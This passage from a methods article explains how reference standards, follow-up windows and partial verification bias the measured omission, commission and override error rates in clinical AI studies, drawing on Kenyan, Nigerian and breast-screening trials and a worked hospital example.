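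The method needs at least three raters unless the researchers add further assumptions. With two raters, a yes-or-no question gives a table with four cells, which supplies three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of wrong decisions and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

The model also assumes that raters err independently once the true state is fixed, which justifies multiplying their probabilities together. Raters who read the same record often break this assumption. Suppose 30% of decisions are wrong, and each of three experts approves a wrong decision 20% of the time and a right one 90% of the time. If they err independently, only about 0.5% of the decisions that all three approve will be wrong. But if 10% of the wrong decisions come with a note that leaves out a crucial symptom, and all three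 experts approve those decisions, the figure is about 6%. The model treats these shared mistakes as strong agreement on the truth, and adding more experts who read the same notes would make this worse.

### When the panel has seen the AI's answer

Incorporation bias arises if the panel's verdict depends on the AI output that the study evaluates. A persuasive explanation from the AI may convince an expert as it convinced the clinician.

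Suppose an AI raises 200 flags, 100 true and 100 false. Clinicians act on 90 of the true flags and 40 of the false ones. A panel that can see the AI's flags accepts all 100 true ones, but also accepts 30 false ones. Clinicians had acted on 20 of those 30 and dismissed the other 10. The overlap arises because the most convincing false flags tend to persuade both groups.

| | True state | Panel's verdict |
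|---|---|---|
| False flags | 100 | 70 |
| False flags that clinicians followed | 40 | 20 |
| Commission error rate | 40% | 29% |
| True flags | 100 | 130 |
| True flags that clinicians overrode | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong override rate | 10% | 15% |

The panel has counted 20 commission errors as good catches and ten correct dismissals as wrong overrides. As a result, clinicians appear to trust the AI too little, although their larger problem is trusting it too much. The AI also looks better than it is, because 65% of its flags appear correct.

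If the panel had accepted the same proportion of followed and dismissed flags, the commission error rate would have stayed at 40%, because the numerator and denominator would have shrunk by the same proportion. But 12 of the 40 commission errors would still have disappeared from the count, so a stable rate does not show that the panel was neutral.

As a safeguard, the panel can judge each case twice. It records a verdict before seeing the AI's output, then sees the output and judges again. The first verdict can serve as the reference standard, and the difference between the two measures how much the output changed the panel's judgment. Bertens and colleagues found only two studies that revealed the test result in stages like this.

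### Knowing how the case ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. A reviewer who knows that a patient later had a heart attack may think the warning signs in the note were obvious. Another reviewer may excuse a careless prescription because the patient came to no harm.

Later information is useful when a panel's task is to work out what the patient had. The host-proteome panel had this task, so it sensibly used data from the whole course of each illness. Bertens and colleagues found that 21 of 79 panels used information from follow-up. Such information becomes a problem when the panel has to decide whether a doctor should have known the diagnosis on the first day.

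A panel can judge both the decision and the patient's condition if researchers ask about the decision first. Members initially see only what was available to the clinician and record whether the decision was reasonable. They then see the later tests and outcomes and record what was wrong with the patient.

### Judging the note instead of the care

Most panels judge a decision from a record written by the person who made it, without meeting the patient. An AI may improve that record without improving the care.

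In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested language model feedback at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, then revised the plans after receiving the feedback. An on-site physician examined the same patients independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of each plan, in random order and without being told which was which. For 59 patients, two academic physicians also rated both versions, using the written notes and laboratory results.

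| Raters | Patients | Plans with an error before AI feedback | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians | 450 | 64.2% | −0.9 points, not significant |
| On-site physicians | 59 | 93.2% | −3.6 points, not significant |
| Academic physicians | Same 59 | 63.4% | −15.8 points, significant |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement that the on-site physicians did not, mainly in patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose plans changed after the AI feedback. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to benefit from more aggressive treatment. The difference therefore doesn't prove that good writing misled the academic physicians. The sample is also not typical, because the researchers chose these 59 patients based on the on-site physicians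 having rated the first version of the plan badly or the two versions very differently.

On-site physicians are also an imperfect standard, because they compared each plan with their own and could count a sensible alternative as an error. But laboratory tests gave little sign that the physicians had overlooked a large benefit from the AI feedback. After the feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. They dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. Treatment for these conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

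Abaluck and colleagues also judged the advice itself against the on-site physician's plan, using a language model to classify it. Their counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The second figure resembles a commission error rate, except that "wrong" here means different from one physician's plan.

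Physicians in the study also tended to judge whichever version they saw first more harshly. The researchers left visits from the first weeks out of the ratings because a software fault had always put the unassisted version first. Keeping the raters blind was also hard. They guessed which version was AI-assisted somewhat better than chance and gave better ratings to the version they thought was assisted, but adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the estimated effect of the AI.

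### Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya

Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025 and drew a random sample of 5,666 for rating. Their main results cover the seven weeks after an initial month in which clinicians got used to the tool. They had the physicians rate each record for errors in four areas, and then gave the same instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had AI Consult:

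| Type of error | Physician raters | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The 95% confidence intervals from the physicians' ratings were 7% to 24% for diagnosis and 7% to 18% for treatment. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14, according to these ratings.

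The AI graders generally found larger differences, especially in history-taking and treatment. They also agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so Korom and colleagues suggest that AI graders could make such reviews cheaper. But clinicians with AI Consult had spent weeks writing records that would satisfy a language model, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the AI graders' results. The AI graders' agreement with physicians would not rule this out if both preferred the same style of record.

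The physicians' ratings may have a milder form of the same problem. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. The raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, but they could see which notes were more detailed. History-taking, where the written note is most of the evidence, showed the largest improvement. Some of this improvement could be real, because better notes may reflect better questions to the patient. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

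Patients' own reports did not show a clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Because the sample was random, the raters also reviewed visits in which AI Consult had raised no concern. The system ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so the researchers knew what it would have shown those clinicians. Raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits when the system's last response about the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% when it was red. A review of alerts alone would therefore have missed many apparent errors. The 20.5% is not an omission error rate, because the denominator includes visits with no problem to miss.

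Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial mainly to test whether the tool helped patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The panel decided which of the reported events counted as treatment failure. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or inappropriate prescription.

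Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The difference was not significant after adjustment (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted odds ratio is below 1, even though the raw failure rate was higher in the AI group, because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the control group.

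The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and here the AI group did better. Its odds of a more favourable rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. As in Nigeria, reviewers of written records found an improvement that was harder to find elsewhere.

### The review of 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the plan, had described this kind of check on the AI's advice in advance. The panel judged 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases, or 71.6%.

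The 71.6% figure includes more than wrong overrides, because clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases. Even if the panel considered all of those rejections unjustified, the other 484 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. Many of these clinicians may have corrected one problem and left another. A few may have followed unsafe advice, which would be a commission error. The panel also had to see the AI's advice to judge it, so incorporation bias could have raised the number of responses it considered unjustified.

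The trial's methods do not describe a comparable review of decisions in visits without a red alert. Because the alert review leaves out those visits, it cannot be used to calculate an omission error rate. The review of 2,000 records covered both groups and included ratings of the diagnosis and treatment plan, but the article does not break those ratings down by alert colour. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and the alert colours, which may let other researchers make part of the comparison.

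The earlier safety review by Agweyu and colleagues comes closer to counting commission errors. Its panel found 115 harmful recommendations, and 67 of them (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so they were evidently not copying everything the AI suggested. Some of the 67 may still have matched what the clinician already intended to do.

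### A poor decision or a bad outcome?

The gap between the panel ratings and the patient outcomes raises an old disagreement about what makes a decision wrong. Some people call a decision wrong if it was a poor choice given the information available at the time, while others call it wrong if patients come to harm.

Supporters of judging the decision itself point out that outcomes depend heavily on luck. A patient may die even when the clinician misses nothing, and most patients in primary care recover even after poor treatment. In the trial, about 98% of patients in both groups had no recorded treatment failure, which left little room for better decisions to improve that figure. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admission or death.

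Outcomes that patients report or control can also make the wrong decision look better. In the study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers suspect that patients were happier when they got the medicine they had hoped for.

One argument for judging decisions by patient outcomes is that expert ratings can be unreliable. Experts often disagree with each other and usually see only the paperwork. If an AI produces records that experts like, its ratings may improve even though patients do no better. Experts can also share a mistaken belief about good treatment, which only outcomes would reveal.

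The Kenyan trial's result on treatment failure is compatible with the physicians' ratings being right, but also with the AI having improved little except the notes. The ratings imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. For a rough calculation, suppose that an error doubles the risk of treatment failure and that treatment fails in 2.0% of patients without the tool. The tool would then reduce failures to about 1.9%, or one fewer per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which includes both this reduction and no change.

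Omission and commission errors depend on the true state of the case, so a panel can't count them by judging only whether the clinician's response was justified. Such a panel will excuse a clinician who followed a convincing but false flag and fault one who ignored a false flag out of laziness, even though only the second clinician decided correctly. To measure how often the person and the AI get a case wrong, researchers should ask the panel what the patient actually had or needed, and record its opinion of the clinician's reasoning separately.

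## Following cases over time to find what was missed

When neither the AI nor the radiologist flags anything on a mammogram, the record shows a normal result, even if there is a tumour. Experts could reread the images, but they might miss the same tumour, and doctors can't justify a biopsy on every woman who appears healthy. Researchers can instead wait to see which women later develop cancer. Breast screening suits this follow-up because women return every few years and a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer.

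Researchers first record what the AI flagged and what the radiologists decided. They then choose a follow-up window, the period in which a later diagnosis counts against the original decision, and search for diagnoses within it. In breast screening, screen-detected cancers are those that doctors confirm after radiologists recall a woman for more tests. Interval cancers are found after a negative screening and before the next scheduled one, often because the woman notices a lump. Next-round cancers are found at the next screening.

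The registry entry for a late-found cancer is the same whether the original decision was an omission error or a wrong override, so researchers need the stored AI output to tell the two apart.

### How long to wait

The right follow-up period depends on how quickly a missed problem becomes apparent. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult followed patients for 14 days, which is long enough for many infections to get better or worse, but a breast tumour may take years to cause symptoms.

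In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show how much the length of the follow-up window matters. They ran a Google AI system on past mammograms from 115,973 women in the British screening programme, which invites women every three years. Their 39-month window was long enough to include the next screening. Of the 2,001 cancers diagnosed in that time, 876 were screen-detected, 336 were interval cancers and 789 were next-round cancers.

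The AI's sensitivity was 54.1% when all these cancers were counted and 91.3% when only the screen-detected ones were. Its specificity barely changed (94.3% and 94.1%), because 1,125 extra cancers make little difference among more than 110,000 healthy women. The higher sensitivity is the share of radiologist-detected cancers that the AI also flagged. The lower one also includes cancers diagnosed up to three years after screening, some of which may not have existed when the women were screened.

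A short follow-up window gives quicker results but counts missed cancers as correct negatives if they take longer to appear. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, used a one-year window for 24,427 mammograms at a US hospital group. They counted 205 cancers, 18 of which radiologists had missed. A cancer found after 14 months would not have counted as missed. Nine of the 18 were found only because women at high risk also had MRI scans. Women who had no MRI may have had similar cancers that were not found within the year.

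Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, needed longer follow-up because they were looking for mammograms that an AI had scored as suspicious although the woman had no cancer. They required two further negative screening rounds, or up to six years. After that long without a cancer being found, it is very unlikely that the woman had one at the original screening. But the same window would be unreliable for counting missed cancers, because a tumour diagnosed in the fifth year may have started growing after the original mammogram. Long follow-up also restricts the study to women who keep attending.

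No single cutoff solves both problems. But researchers can at least report screen-detected, interval and next-round cancers separately, so readers can see how much a result depends on the cancers found later.

### Finding the late cancers in the records

A woman with a new lump may go to a different hospital from the one that screened her. Researchers therefore match screening records to a cancer registry, usually by an identity number or by name and date of birth. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening*, a study of AI models that predict cancer risk, found its interval cancers this way. Ambinder and colleagues instead searched their own institution's health records, where a woman diagnosed elsewhere could appear healthy.

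Gaps in the records usually make screening look better than it is. Suppose screening finds 70 cancers and another 30 are diagnosed later, so its sensitivity is 70%. If the registry contains only 20 of those 30, the measured sensitivity is 70 out of 90, or 78%. Cancers found by screening are less likely to be missing from the records because the screening service arranges the tests that confirm them.

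Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) assembled the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres for *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Most of the mammograms dated from 2016. The centres' own records held fewer interval cancers than the national system had reported, so the researchers added cases from 2011 to 2018 to match the national number. This corrected the total but could not show whether the unrecorded cancers resembled the recorded ones.

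Registries can also put a cancer in the wrong group. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) collected 49 recorded interval cancers from a Norwegian trial, and one turned out to have been found at screening.

Some women move away, die or stop attending before follow-up ends. Suppose 10,000 women have a negative screening, and interval cancers appear at a steady rate of 1 per 1,000 women per year. If 2,000 women leave after the first year, researchers will see 18 cancers in two years instead of 20. Treating the women who left as healthy gives a two-year rate of 1.8 per 1,000. A better method counts only the time during which researchers could have learned of a diagnosis. The 8,000 women who stayed contribute two years each and the others contribute one, for a total of 18,000 woman-years. Eighteen cancers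 in that time is 1 per 1,000 per year, which gives the correct two-year rate of 2.0 per 1,000.

That calculation works only if the women who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If some left because they had fallen ill, the rate will still be too low.

Warren and colleagues wanted a later normal mammogram to confirm each negative result, so they replaced women under 68 who lacked one with women who had one. They matched the replacements on age, the outcome of the original screening, and whether it was the woman's first. They kept women of 68 and over who had no later mammogram, because the programme would not normally invite them again. The replacements made the negative labels more trustworthy, but the study then depended on the assumption that women who return for screening resemble those who do not.

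### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest randomised test of AI in breast screening so far, used interval cancers as its main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes how 105,934 women were randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers counted as interval cancers those diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years for women who had reached their last scheduled screening.

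The table combines the results with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The analysis left out 19 women.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
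| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior to standard screening, meaning that its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher, a margin fixed in advance. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is within the margin, AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although ecancer reports the 12% reduction as a finding. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

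Sensitivity did rise significantly (p = 0.031). The two results are compatible because of how the trial calculated sensitivity:

sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 / (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

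The extra detections were also much harder to attribute to chance. If the AI made no difference, about four trials in ten would show a gap in interval cancers at least as large as the one between 82 and 93, but about two in 1,000 would show a gap in detections at least as large as the one between 338 and 262.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers surfaced before the next screening. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced in that interval, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers instead of 82. The AI group may by chance have had more cancers to begin with, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Most of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced at the next screening or later, or never. Detecting a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in a woman's lifetime is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes her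 to treatment she did not need.

Finding slow-growing cancers can therefore raise sensitivity without benefiting patients. If all 76 extra cancers had grown too slowly to cause symptoms, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% and no woman would have avoided an interval cancer. The formula counts a harmless tumour as a success if screening finds it, but not as a failure if screening misses it and it is never diagnosed.

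The types of cancer suggest that this extreme case did not occur. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. Most of these invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and 21 were more aggressive subtypes. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they started. About half of those were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase.

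An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is reasonable, but researchers would expect to see small tumours that have not spread both when screening catches dangerous cancers early and when it picks up slow ones. Future screening rounds could help to distinguish the two. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, women in the AI group should later have fewer cancers than women in the control group, provided both groups then have the same kind of screening. If the extra cancers would never have surfaced, this difference will not appear.

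Follow-up is also slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial used version 1.7.0 of the AI, but Moshina and colleagues were already using version 2.1.0 for their review in 2025. They warn that performance may vary substantially between versions.

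MASAI compared two complete ways of screening. Its totals do not show how many of the 82 interval cancers the AI had flagged and the radiologists had dismissed, so they do not give a wrong override rate or an omission error rate.

### Counting the cancers that readers dismissed

Warren and colleagues came closer to counting those errors in a study from the British AIMS project. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and some cases then go to arbitration, where further readers review them and make the final decision. One of the study's two London centres sent a mammogram to arbitration if the two readers disagreed, and the other did so if either reader wanted a recall.

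The researchers used the original decisions of both readers for the human arm. For the AI arm, they replaced the second reader with the Google AI. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. In the AI arm, they saw the areas the AI had marked. After exclusions, the analysis covered 45,602 women, of whom 723 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

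The table shows sensitivity by when the cancer came to light. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader, human or AI, counted as detection.

| Cancers | Number | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
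| All | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

The 100% in the first row is circular, because a cancer could be screen-detected only if at least one of the original readers had wanted to recall the woman. Those readers could not have missed any cancer in that group, so the AI could equal their score but not beat it. Any cancer that only the AI would have caught belongs to one of the later groups, so a study limited to screen-detected cancers gives the human readers an unfair advantage.

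The human arm scores below 100% after arbitration because the new pairs did not always repeat the original decision. They decided not to recall about 26 women whose cancers the screening service had found.

With all 723 cancers included, final sensitivity was 48.0% in the human arm and 49.2% in the AI arm. Final specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%. The AI arm was non-inferior on both measures, with a margin of five percentage points. Sensitivity was near 50% partly because the denominator includes cancers found up to three years later, some of which radiologists could not have seen at the original screening.

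Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about a third of the interval and next-round cancers, more than twice as many as the human arm. Most of that advantage disappeared when the pairs decided whom to recall. Across all groups, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who were diagnosed with cancer within the window: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers.

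The next table shows how each error rate grows as more of the follow-up period is included. The numbers of wrong overrides come from Warren and colleagues. The other figures are reconstructed from their published percentages and may be off by a case or two.

| Cancers counted | Flagged by the AI | Wrong overrides | Not flagged by the AI | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected only | 332 | 13 (4%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
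| Also interval | 369 | 41 (11%) | 119 | 110 (92%) |
| Also next-round | 437 | 93 (21%) | 286 | 274 (96%) |

When only screen-detected cancers are counted, the readers appear to have rejected about one in 25 of the AI's correct flags. With full follow-up, the figure is about one in five. The omission error rate rises too, because the first human reader also missed most of the later-detected cancers that the AI did not flag.

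The AI may flag a woman who has cancer but mark a harmless spot instead of the cancer, and a reader who dismisses that spot has judged it correctly. Expert readers outside the study had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women whose flags were overruled. In 36 of those 84, the AI had not marked the cancer. If those 36 don't count as correct flags, the number of wrong overrides falls from 93 to 57, or to 48 if the nine women without a known location are also left out.

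The 36 cancers would then become omission errors, and the total number of missed cancers would stay the same. Researchers could also defend the original count of 93 because, as Moshina and colleagues suggest, recalling a woman for the wrong spot might still have led to further tests that found the cancer.

The location of the AI's mark matters in other studies too. Ambinder and colleagues found that the AI gave a raised risk score to 10 of the 18 mammograms with missed cancers, but marked the actual cancer in only three.

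In the same follow-up, 3,124 women flagged by the AI remained free of cancer. Arbitration correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of them, but the other 817 (26%) were recalled unnecessarily. These recalls fit the definition of a commission error, although the first reader, who had not seen the AI's output, may also have wanted to recall some of these women.

The pairs dismissed AI flags for 2,400 women, 93 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 26 recalls per cancer, compared with about five among the women actually recalled in the AI arm. Tests at the time might still not have found every cancer, because some may have been too small or not yet present. A reader could therefore dismiss a flag for good reasons and still be wrong by the reference standard. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, but these were available for three-quarters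 of the 93 women, and Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have dismissed some flags because they saw no change since the previous screening.

### Whether anyone could have seen the cancer

Researchers can return to the original images to find out which late cancers were visible. Moshina and colleagues did this for 46 interval cancers found within two years of screening in Bergen, Norway. The women had been screened with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Three radiologists reviewed the images together, knowing where each cancer had later appeared but not seeing the AI's marks.

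| Category | What the radiologists saw at the site of the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| True negative | Nothing that called for a recall | 19 (41%) |
| Minimal signs, non-specific | Vague signs that did not call for a recall | 9 (20%) |
| Minimal signs, significant | Subtle signs that would not necessarily justify a recall | 10 (22%) |
| False negative | An obvious sign, and so a probable reader error | 8 (17%) |

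All 46 original decisions count as wrong if the reference standard is a cancer diagnosis within two years, but only eight look like clear human errors. Of the 19 true negatives, 17 were found to have cancer in the second year, and Moshina and colleagues think that most of the 19 may have been fast-growing tumours that were not visible at screening. If a tumour had not yet formed, there was nothing to miss, and the case is not an omission error. If it existed but did not show on the image, the omission was real, but a more careful reader could not have prevented it.

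Lund University's headline for the MASAI results, "Fewer missed cancer cases", omits this distinction. Ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

The share of cancers that reviewers call missed depends heavily on how they do the review. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which this share ranged from 4% to 40%. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) sorted 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme into two categories instead of four and classed 31% as potentially missed (*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). The Norwegian figure is 17% if only obvious signs count and 39% if significant minimal signs count too.

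Hindsight bias probably raises these figures, because a radiologist who knows where a tumour appeared will look harder at that spot. Reviewers could reduce this bias by first reading the images mixed with those of healthy women, without knowing which women later had cancer. The Norwegian reviewers worked for the service whose decisions they were judging, which might have made them more forgiving.

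Moshina and colleagues then compared the radiologists' verdicts with the AI's marks. The AI had marked the right place for 16 of the 46 cancers and only the wrong place for another 11. The radiologists had seen obvious or significant minimal signs in 10 of the 16 correctly marked cancers and had judged only one to be a true negative. The researchers conclude that AI support might have led to earlier diagnosis of up to 22% of the interval cancers. However, the AIMS readers overruled the AI on 80 of the roughly 105 interval and next-round cancers it flagged, so the number of women actually diagnosed earlier could be much smaller.

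## Which decisions get confirmed, and how that shifts the error rates

Cancer registries let screening researchers learn what became of nearly every woman in a study, but few other fields have an equivalent. Hospitals usually have only partial verification, meaning that they confirm the true state of some cases and never learn the rest. The cases they confirm tend to be the ones that somebody found suspicious.

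Leaving some results unconfirmed is often unavoidable, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues showed in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011). A PET scan for cancer that has spread may show bright spots that doctors can biopsy, but a clear scan gives them no site to biopsy. Angiography can reveal a blood clot in the lungs, but it is invasive and can cause serious complications, so doctors consider it unethical for patients at low risk. Patients and doctors also sometimes decide against a test. In a study of prostate cancer detection, 145 of 1,000 men had results that called for a biopsy, but 54 of those men did not have one, for unknown reasons.

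When a person decides with AI advice, both the advice and the decision can affect whether anyone checks the case. An invented example shows how much this shifts the measured error rates, because the truth about every case in it is known.

### The example with every case confirmed

A hospital uses an AI on 10,000 cases, 500 of which contain a problem. The AI flags 450 of the 500 and 950 of the 9,500 harmless cases. Staff see the advice and decide whether to act.

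| AI advice | Staff | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Act | 430 | 285 (commission errors) | 715 |
| Flag | Do not act | 20 (wrong overrides) | 665 | 685 |
| Silence | Act | 20 | 85 (unaided false alarms) | 105 |
| Silence | Do not act | 30 (omission errors) | 8,465 | 8,495 |
| Total | | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Staff make 420 wrong decisions. Their omission error rate is 60%, because they miss 30 of the 50 problems the AI doesn't flag. Their commission error rate is 30%, because they act on 285 of the 950 false flags. They act on 450 of the 500 problems, so staff and AI together have a sensitivity of 90%. The AI alone has the same sensitivity. The two match only because staff happen to override 20 true flags and catch 20 problems the AI missed.

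The next table gives the rates the hospital would calculate under three common ways of choosing cases to confirm. The decisions are the same in every column. In the last column, the hospital counts a decision as correct whenever staff and the AI agree.

| | All cases | Only cases that staff acted on | Cases that staff or the AI flagged | Only disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases confirmed | 10,000 | 820 | 1,505 | 790 |
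| Omission error rate | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Commission error rate | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Wrong override rate | 4.4% | 0% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Unaided false alarm rate | 1.0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity of staff with AI | 90% | 100% | 95.7% | 97.4% |

### Confirming only the cases that staff acted on

Suppose the hospital runs a confirming test only when staff act. It tests 820 cases and finds 450 problems. Staff acted on every case tested, so their measured sensitivity is 100%. It would also be 100% if they had caught only 50 problems. The human readers in the AIMS study scored perfectly on screen-detected cancers for the same reason.

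The measured omission error rate is 0% because the hospital never checks the cases in which staff did nothing. The measured commission error rate is 100% because the data include all 285 false flags that staff followed but none of the 665 that they correctly dismissed.

A commission error rate of 100% would make most researchers suspicious, so they might instead treat every unconfirmed case as harmless. The 685 flags that staff dismissed would then all count as false, and the commission error rate would be 285 out of 970, or 29%. This is close to the actual rate only because very few of the dismissed flags in this example were true. The omission error rate would still be 0% and the sensitivity still 100%, because the assumption counts every missed problem as a correct decision.

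The hospital can still calculate some figures correctly. It confirmed all 715 flags that staff acted on, and 430 of them, or 60%, were true. It can also report that 20 of the 105 actions without a flag were justified. These figures cover only the cases that staff acted on, so they don't include what staff missed. It is useful to know that 40% of the flags staff followed were false, but that is not the commission error rate.

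### Confirming every case that staff or the AI flagged

A more careful hospital also confirms the flags that staff dismissed, so it checks all 1,400 of the AI's flags and the 105 cases in which staff acted without one. It finds 470 of the 500 problems, and its commission error and wrong override rates are both correct.

The omission error rate remains 0% because the hospital knows about a problem the AI didn't flag only if staff acted on it. It knows about 20 of these problems, and the other 30 are among the 8,495 unflagged cases. Sensitivity is also too high, at 450 out of 470, because the denominator leaves out those 30.

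The hospital's data contain no information about omission errors. This gap is easy to miss because the hospital has reviewed every flag and every action, and the rates it can compare with outside evidence may look reasonable. If staff had caught only one of the AI's 50 missed problems, the hospital would still have calculated an omission error rate of 0%, with one case in the denominator.

A review that covers only flagged cases is even narrower. For instance, a panel in Kenya reviewed 1,000 red alerts, so its sample included no cases in which clinicians acted without an alert.

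### Adjudicating only the disagreements

Sending every case to an expert panel is expensive and seems wasteful when the person and the AI agree. Some researchers therefore send only the disagreements to the panel and count every agreement as correct. In the example, this reduces the panel's work from 10,000 cases to 790.

Reviewing only the disagreements also removes 315 of the 420 errors from the count. Omission and commission errors both involve agreeing with a wrong AI, so neither can appear among the disagreements. The panel finds only the 20 wrong overrides and the 85 unaided false alarms, so the hospital reports 105 errors.

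Agreement between staff and the AI is not especially reliable in this example. They agreed that 715 cases contained a problem, but 285 of those cases (40%) did not.

Staff were right in 685 of the 790 disagreements, or 87%, so when they disagree with this AI they should usually trust their own judgement. However, this figure doesn't measure how often they should have disagreed and didn't.

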